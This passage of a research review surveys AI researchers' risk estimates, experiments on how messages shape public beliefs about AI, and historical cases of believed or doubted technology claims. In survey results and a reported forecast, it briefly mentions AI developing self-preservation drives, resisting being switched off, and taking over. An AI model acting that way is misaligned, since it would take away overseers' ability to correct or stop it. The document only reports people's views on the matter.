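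This objection is fair for the questions that contain the assumption, but the question that produced the 5% median doesn't contain it, so a researcher who thought such machines impossible could have answered 0%. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, made a better objection to that question. He said the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction, so respondents may have had very different events in mind.

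Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism. That is a reason to check the wording of the questions carefully, but anyone can do so.

### What researchers worry about most

In a survey in June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, allowing up to three per answer.

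Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% that named hype. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence.

That conclusion goes too far, because 51% of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The five categories total 12%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted twice.

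But the categories for harmful use should then be combined too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers therefore mentioned worries about how people use AI roughly twice as often as worries about AI escaping control. Comparing the 25% with the 3.4% would have given a ratio of about seven to one.

The UCL team considers the answers in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* valuable as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions. A person's main worry doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

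### How one group could give both results

Suppose 100 researchers answer both AI Impacts' question and UCL's:

| Researchers | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1% | Misinformation |
| 35 | 5% | Misuse |
| 16 | 10% | Job losses |
| 4 | 50% | Extinction |

The median estimate is 5%, and 55 of the 100 researchers give 5% or more, but only four name extinction as their main worry. A campaigner could accurately report that more than half of researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, while a critic could accurately report that 96% worry more about something else. The 35 researchers in the second row aren't contradicting themselves, because misuse is already happening and they think extinction is unlikely ever to happen.

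However, the mean in this example is only 5.8%, compared with 16.2% in the AI Impacts survey. For the mean to be that high, many more people would have to give high probabilities, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 40% would probably name it as their main worry. The difference between the questions explains how the median can be low and few people mention extinction, but probably not the whole gap between the two surveys. UCL's narrow category accounts for some of the rest, and the two teams also surveyed different people.

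### Why researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these estimates. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied.

Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 51% agreed that these drives will emerge, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly.

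In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so people on both sides of the debate can quote the results. Those shares add up to 120%, which means at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably hold both views by thinking the danger is real but smaller than people generally claim.

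Field found that the least worried people were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. For example, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. He suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts better.

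Knowing little about AI safety may make people less worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about it. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample differed sharply from everyone else, and most of them came from the fellowship where Field worked. Still, a researcher who is sure that we can always turn AI off, but has never heard the argument that it might resist, hasn't answered an important objection.

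*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who also disagreed about whether AI that improves itself would lead to an intelligence explosion. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common each view is among researchers, though they can bring out people's reasons.

### Who counts as an expert, and who answers

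Surveys differ in whom they count as experts. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in technical venues, and Margaret Mitchell, an ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. UCL's list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The 350 "experts" that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed about AI's future were foreign policy specialists, who probably know more than programmers about how governments behave but less about neural networks.

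Most of the people invited to these surveys did not answer:

| Survey | People invited | Answers analysed | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | About 20,000 | 2,778 | About 14% |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey.

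Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. If half of AI Impacts' respondents would put the risk at 5% or more, that half is only 7% of the people invited. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 7%, if all the people who didn't respond would have given lower numbers, to 93%, if they all would have given 5% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't rule them out from the survey's answers alone.

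The people who didn't answer may well differ from those who did. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers, and she suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply. Dietterich declined because he disliked the questions. If many sceptics did the same, AI Impacts' figures are too high.

A more extreme case of self-selection comes from a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, where the audience was likely to be worried about extinction already. Before the event, the organisers asked them a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% and a median answer in the 40–60% range, ten times the researchers' median.

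### Where researchers and the public differ

Stanford HAI compares the views of American AI experts with those of the public, using surveys Pew Research Center ran in 2024. Pew's 1,013 experts had written for or presented at AI conferences. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next twenty years.

| Area | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
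| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| News | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The public and experts agree more about jobs than the gap of 50 percentage points suggests. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 64% of the public expected fewer and 5% expected more. Among experts, 39% expected fewer and 19% expected more. Experts were therefore also more likely to expect losses than gains, by about two to one, though many of them seem to think AI will improve the work that remains.

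UCL's survey found a similar gap in optimism. Of the researchers it surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, while 36% of the public did. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those working in Britain gave broadly similar answers.

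When asked to pick harms from a list, the public and the researchers chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. After those, the public worried about worse customer service, while the researchers worried about people spending less time together.

Researchers seem to be hopeful about AI even though they see its risks. Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public, according to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues. Researchers may see benefits that outsiders miss, but they also earn their living from AI, and these surveys can't show which affects their views more.

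The groups are closer on regulation. Pew found that both experts and the public wanted more of it, and two-thirds of UCL's researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. But Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in an international survey that averaged 54%. Only 5% of CFR's foreign policy experts expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

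### Who can speak for the field

Surveys suggest that AI researchers as a group neither dismiss extinction nor expect catastrophe, so neither critics nor people who warn of catastrophe can claim to speak for the field. Around four in ten of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction, or something as bad, at least a 10% chance, but the median estimate was 5%. Only 9% of researchers in UCL's survey thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

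Critics have better evidence for their claim that few researchers name extinction as their main worry. They can also cite an AAAI survey of 475 members, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who warn about AI can fairly say that many researchers take the risk seriously, and the 77% figure from Field's survey suggests that most do, though his sample is small.

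None of this shows how large the risk is. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before giving a number.

### How quickly the answers go out of date

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Stanford HAI reports that across 68 forecasts, the experts consistently expected faster progress than the public did. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

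Even experts have underestimated some AI abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey wave in which the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test, years earlier than predicted, although the problems change over time and later versions may be harder.

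The panel was more accurate in the April and May 2026 wave, though AI still progressed quickly. The experts forecast how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the rise they expected by December had already happened.

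Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, if that happens, was 2050. Because this date assumes that AGI arrives, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% times 50%), rather than 50%.

Among the experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, also rose, from 38% to 53%. Experts remained more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the United States over twenty years, which 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected to be positive. But about two-thirds of each group thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

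Some prominent people changed their forecasts again after METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes several of these changes, including Christiano's prediction that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and notes that there are many sceptics. These individual opinions can't show how far the whole field has moved.

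A survey reported in the same month suggests that researchers have become more worried about the pace of AI development. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). The public seems to feel much the same, since 64% of Americans in an October poll said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

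In UCL's 2024 survey, by contrast, about 40% of researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). Anyone who wanted to slow or stop AI should have been among that 40%, so support for slowing down has probably grown since then, unless the two surveys reached different kinds of researchers.

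## Experiments: what changes people's beliefs about AI

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different texts and then ask them all the same questions. Random assignment makes large groups much alike at the start, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the texts. Experiments can therefore test whether a warning or a promise about AI changes what people believe, which opinion polls can't do. They show that the content of a message affects beliefs, though often only modestly. Much less is known about the effect of who delivers it.

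### Extinction headlines and present harms

Many critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The three studies ran between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain.

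One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

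The table compares the group that read about extinction with the control group. The last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Belief | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
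| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people slightly more ready to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 6–7% of the range of the five-point scale. Six of the seven results for immediate harm also rose, though they would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from it. Only one of those six increases was clearly more than chance.

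The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, whose p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not appear again in Study 3, which was larger. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

In all the groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. But they rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, since human extinction would do more damage than job losses. Some may have been rating how seriously they took each danger rather than how much damage it would do.

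The experiments make it unlikely that reading a few headlines about extinction causes people to stop caring about bias or job losses. They provide weaker evidence about the effects of the 2023 coverage, because participants had already lived through it. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about all of them at once. They would have to choose if they were asked to divide a fixed budget between safety research and help for people whom AI has already harmed. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings in the first two studies, but their published test relies on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

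Institutions could also be distracted even if individuals aren't. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget, so more time or money for one danger can mean less for another, even if every member worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's claim that fear of extinction helped companies escape regulation was about politicians, so these experiments don't refute it.

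The claim that warnings about extinction distract institutions from current harm needs separate evidence, however. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that investment in AI and worry about extinction could have risen together because ChatGPT caused both. It accepts that warnings could distract if they were abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harm. To find out whether warnings did distract institutions, researchers would have to examine budgets and parliamentary agendas and estimate what they would have contained without the warnings.

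### Before-and-after studies

Earlier studies reported much bigger effects from news about extinction, but they had no control group. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven news items, with 50 people per item. Before and after seeing the item, participants named three possible causes of human extinction within a century, estimated the probability of extinction and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

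After reading an article in The Economist, 52% of people showed more awareness of AI as a possible cause, compared with 48% for items from CNBC, CNN and Time (an article by Yudkowsky) and about 30% for two items from Fox News. Average estimates of the probability rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

Some of this increase would probably have occurred even if the article had changed no one's beliefs. Someone asked to name three causes of extinction just after reading that AI could kill everyone will remember the article. People may also guess what answer the researchers want and give it, or change their answer because being asked again made them think harder. Suppose concern rises by 1.5 points among people who read the article and by 0.5 among people who read about gardening and answer the same questions twice. The article's effect is then 1 point,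 but without the second group, researchers would estimate it at 1.5.

Concern rose by 7–15% of the scale, compared with 3–7% for belief in catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The missing control group may explain part of the gap, but whole articles and videos could also have a stronger effect than headlines, and concern and belief are different measures.

The Observatory suggests that news changes people's beliefs more when they trust the outlet. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55–62% for Fox News. But the outlets also carried different stories in different formats, some featuring well-known people or professors, so the study can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of the item's quality. With only 50 people per item, the 18-point gap between 48% and 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

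Comparing two waves of the survey is more informative, because it uses answers people gave before they saw any news item. The share who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, an increase of 78% (the Observatory mistakenly reports 178%). ChatGPT became famous and warnings about AI multiplied in those months, so either could have caused the rise.

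The Harvard event on AI and extinction had the same weakness. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the physicist who moderated the conversation, reports that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

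The study gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. This is strong evidence that answers moved up more often than down, but not that the arguments caused the shift. People who have just listened to a speaker in person may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Only about half of the roughly 180 audience members answered both surveys, and those Soares annoyed may have been less willing to fill in the second.

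### Scientist, journalist or chief executive

The best experiment on whether the messenger changes people's beliefs about AI is about its effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text that either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using as much energy as whole countries. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the group that read nothing gave it an average of 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved the average.

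| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message moved the average by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by at most about 2. The messenger significantly affected only one of the opinions that Brodeur and colleagues measured, which was how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

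This is good evidence that the messenger doesn't always matter, but the two messengers were very similar. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so everyone who read a text was hearing from scientists, directly or indirectly. Neither messenger had anything to sell, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would discount the same message from a company that makes AI.

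Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed policy messages to 1,601 people and randomly labelled each message as the work of an AI, a human expert or neither. The messages were persuasive, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive they were. Readers seem to have judged the messages by their arguments.

Claims about AGI often give readers much less to judge than a text about energy, which can explain where the electricity goes. A lay reader can check little about the claim that "AGI will arrive by 2030", so the speaker's name may be most of the evidence. Stuart and colleagues found that prominent backers mattered most to companies about which little was known, and prominent speakers could likewise matter most for claims that give readers little to judge. If so, experiments with well-explained messages will underestimate how much credibility a famous scientist can lend to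 a forecast made without explanation.

*Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on criticism of AI attributed to experts. The 102 participants, recruited at universities in China, saw invented posts criticising AI in the style of the social network Weibo. Some posts appeared under the profile of a credible expert and others under the profile of someone with little expertise. Participants rated AI as slightly more useful after criticism from experts (4.77 out of 7) than after criticism from people with little expertise (4.58).

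This result is consistent with Vinsel's idea of criti-hype, in which criticism advertises the technology, but it doesn't show that criticism raised anyone's opinion of AI, because nobody in the experiment read praise or a neutral text. Expert criticism may just have lowered it less. Liu and colleagues' experts were a mix of academic scientists, AI executives and people who recommend AI tools, so finding out which kind of speaker had the effect would require testing each group separately.

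Field also randomly assigned readings in his survey of AI experts. Each person read a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. These texts differ in content as well as author, so the design can compare whole arguments but can't isolate the author's effect. With 111 people in four groups, the survey could reliably detect only large differences.

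No published experiment seems to have randomly attributed the same claim about AI's power or danger to a scientist, a chief executive or an investor. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of the critics' thesis that researchers and investors make ambitious claims believable, and it would not be hard to run. Participants would read one promise or one warning, attributed to a professor, a chief executive, a venture investor or nobody, then say whether they believed it and how powerful and valuable they thought the company's technology was.

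The number of people needed in each group is roughly

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share who believe the claim and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If about half believe it and a difference of 5 percentage points matters, each group needs 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600 people. Four speakers and two claims make eight groups, or 12,800 people, which is about a fifth more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

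If researchers lend credibility, people should believe a claim more when it carries the professor's name than when it carries no name. If the marketing argument is right, a warning from a chief executive should raise people's estimate of what the company's technology can do, whether or not they trust that executive. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so the executive's name might also make people believe both the promise and the warning less.

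### Whether fear sells

A few experiments have tested part of the marketing argument on consumers, and the results mostly count against it. *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"*, a research summary from the American Marketing Association (AMA), describes four experiments on advertising that presents AI as superior to people. The start-up Artisan AI, for example, promoted its artificial worker with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans".

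Such advertising made people see AI as a threat to humanity. It also lowered their opinion of the brand and made them more inclined to boycott it. People who were already anxious about AI reacted most strongly, while those with little anxiety were neutral. Adding a message that the AI wasn't conscious and was better only at particular tasks reduced the fear. A company that wants to please consumers would apparently do better to describe its AI more modestly. AMA gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they could be too small to matter to a company's sales.

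Fear of AI may also hurt companies that don't make AI. *How AI-induced existential threats affect consumer skepticism toward corporate marketing communications* combines a survey with four experiments on hotels and travel. It reports that people who felt AI threatened human existence became more sceptical of companies' advertisements and claims of social responsibility.

Brodeur and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of bad news. The text about AI's energy use lowered people's stated intention to use AI by 9.3 points. The favourable text made them more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8.0 points, even though it was mainly about saving energy in buildings. However, a company is unlikely to boast about high energy use, and none of these experiments tested the marketing argument's central message, in which a company calls the technology dangerous and itself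 careful.

Reading about advances in AI doesn't automatically make people trust it either. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* with a probability sample of 1,491 Americans. In March and April 2024, half read three paragraphs about advances in AI and half read three about other scientific advances. Participants then said how much they trusted each one. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

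| Field | AI text | Other text | Trust in AI compared with the other advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | A program that detects cervical cancer in images | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbots as romantic companions | Brain chemicals involved in love | −1.22 |

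The random assignment is sound, but the texts differ in much more than whether they involve AI. One describes a chatbot that acts as a lover, a product some people find disturbing, while another describes a finding about brain chemistry, which requires nothing of anyone. The medical texts are the best match, since both describe a way to fight cancer, and the gap is smallest between them. However, the researchers accidentally left out the source of the ovarian cancer text. If that made readers trust it less, the real gap is larger than 0.23.

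Some people find AI more attractive when it seems mysterious. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested how much people knew about AI and how willing they were to use it. Across seven studies of students, online participants and 27 countries, those who knew less were typically more willing. Tully and colleagues attribute this to AI seeming more magical to people who know less about it. For example, people may feel awe when a program judges whether a joke is funny, but are less impressed if they know that it does this by matching patterns. When one study randomly varied the kind of task, the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, and people who knew more were more willing to use AI.

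Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge of AI but didn't change it, so something else could explain part of the link. In the study of undergraduates, for example, weaker students may both know less about AI and want more help with their assignments. One of the other studies controlled for general knowledge, and the link remained. The pattern may also be compatible with Annenberg's finding that heavy users had heard the most about AI, since people can hear a lot about AI and still do badly on a test of it.

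People can also be willing to use AI without believing ambitious claims about it. Those who knew less about AI wanted to use it even though they thought it was less capable, and feared it more, than others did. So the study supports the idea that mystery can attract customers, but not that people who know little about AI believe whatever AI companies promise.

Neither the advertising experiments nor Tully's studies sampled investors, who could react very differently because they can profit from a product they dislike or never use if others buy it. A consumer who feels threatened by "Stop Hiring Humans" can refuse to buy, but an investor may see the slogan as a sign that employers will pay a lot to save on wages. Public fear could still reduce what investors are willing to pay, since they should worry about boycotts and new laws.

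It is also unclear whether making AI seem magical persuades investors. Some know the technology well, while others rely on advisers or follow famous funds. Tully and colleagues asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products. All 36 chose people who knew more about AI, so these executives, at least, weren't deliberately exploiting ignorance. To test the marketing argument directly, researchers could send investors the same business plan with and without a founder's warning that the technology could be catastrophic, and compare how many asked for a meeting.

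### Concrete dangers or extinction

Some people who fear extinction from AI think campaigners should talk about more familiar dangers instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can connect to their own lives. On this view, a parent can imagine a chatbot harming a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

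A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the ones they found most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call everything compelling. But the ranking could look the same whether all 18 messages made people more likely to sign a petition or none did. People may also misjudge what would move them to act. A better test would randomly assign people to see one message or none, then compare how many in each group sign.

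Wording matters too. The mental health theme did poorly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people chose the remaining messages as best and worst about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so a better-written warning about extinction might have done better as well. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, so they have a reason to look for messages that succeed, but no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

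They hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the largest risks. But a law that keeps children off companion chatbots might satisfy voters worried about children and do nothing to keep an advanced system under control. However, participants in Engagious's first round of focus groups supported the six safety policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners don't need to convince people that extinction is likely before asking them to support testing or a way to switch off AI in a crisis.

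There is some controlled evidence that a concrete message can change opinions beyond its own topic. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read about AI's energy use were 5.4 points more supportive of environmental regulation for AI companies, on a 200-point scale. They were also 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although the text was only about energy. No group read about extinction, so the experiment can't show whether concrete messages work better than messages about extinction.

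Concrete events can also make people take catastrophe more seriously, as the focus groups' reaction to the Hugging Face break-in suggested. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* tested a similar idea soon after the launch of Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents talk to one another. The study randomly assigned 170 Americans to read either a short article about such networks or material about AI that serves people. Those who read about the networks were more likely to see AI as a threat to human existence. The effect came largely from heavy users of AI, but the sample was too small to conclude much about any subgroup.

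## Case histories: claims compared with what followed

Experiments can show what makes people believe a claim about AI, but not whether they were right to believe it. Only later events can show that, so case histories compare claims with what followed. They are easy to misuse, because a writer can choose cases that support almost any conclusion.

Someone who thinks famous backers are a warning sign will tend to collect notorious failures. Suppose she studies ten frauds and finds a respected name behind nine of them. If 90% of true claims also have such a backer, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the name isn't evidence either way. If only 45% of true claims do, the ratio is 0.5, and a famous backer should halve the odds that a claim is true. She can't learn which case holds from the ten frauds, however well she documents them. She also needs to study claims that came true and claims that experts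 doubted at the time.

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Widely believed | Early researchers' promises about AI; Theranos's blood tests | The Human Genome Project; the mathematical proofs of 2026 |
| Widely doubted | The danger of GPT-2; GPT-5's "solutions" to ten open problems | Claude Mythos's skill at breaking into software |

A claim counts here as believed if people with money or authority acted on it, and as doubted if well-known experts disputed it in public. The cell for doubted and false claims should contain the most cases, since most bold claims fail, but people rarely write histories of claims that nobody took up.

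### Early promises and the Lighthill report

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had built one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon was highly qualified, and he later won a Nobel prize in economics. The US Defense Department's research agency gave the leading AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions.

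Outsiders could watch demonstrations in which programs proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica* or moved toy blocks in response to typed English. But nobody could tell from these demonstrations whether the same methods would work in a street or an office.

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on fluids, for an outside opinion on AI research. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has 30 options at each step and looks ten steps ahead, it faces 30¹⁰ possibilities, or about 590 trillion, so a method that solves a toy problem can fail completely on a slightly larger one. Lighthill had a higher opinion of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but he saw little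 future in general-purpose robots. AI researchers argued with him on BBC television, and British funders then withdrew most of their support for AI in universities.

Simon's dates were badly wrong. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years after his deadline. Lighthill was right about the decade he reviewed, and probably about the next one. But his reputation lent credibility to his doubts, as Simon's had to his promises. Anyone who took his verdict on the methods of 1972 as a verdict on AI as a whole would have been wrong about chess, translation and eventually mathematics.

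In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet two leading AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, but a program beat him easily in 1989.

### Theranos and the human genome

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at nineteen, and said that its machine could run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Her board included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and a former defence secretary, William Perry. The company raised more than $700 million from investors including Rupert Murdoch and the Walton family, the heirs to Walmart. In 2014 it was worth about $9 billion on paper.

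Hardly any of these directors knew much about laboratory medicine, and they weren't independent of one another. Shultz had introduced several of the others, who were his colleagues at the Hoover Institution.

Theranos's claim was easy to test in principle, by taking blood twice and sending one sample to an ordinary laboratory. The company published almost nothing that would have helped, but from 2013 it sold its tests in Walgreens pharmacies, where anyone could make the comparison. The investment firm Google Ventures sent an employee to try the test. Its head later told Business Insider that the staff had asked the employee for an ordinary draw from a vein, and that the firm didn't invest. The investors in the shopping app Nate missed a similar opportunity to test a company's claim.

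In October 2015 John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York sent 60 healthy adults to Theranos and to two conventional laboratories, and reported in 2016 that Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the others. In January 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, of defrauding investors.

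The Human Genome Project had eminent sponsors too. It began in 1990 under James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and its planners promised to read the whole human genome in 15 years for $3 billion. From 1996 the laboratories agreed to post new stretches of sequence online within a day, so any biologist could follow their progress and look for mistakes. In April 2003, two years early, they announced that they had finished. They had read about 92% of the genome, and other scientists completed the rest only in 2022.

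Theranos and the genome project are hard to tell apart by their supporters alone. Unlike Theranos, the genome laboratories published their results as they went along. Publication helped people judge only the promise that had a clear meaning, which was to sequence the genome. President Clinton's prediction in 2000 that the genome would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases had no date or test, and people still argue about how far it has come true.

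### GPT-2

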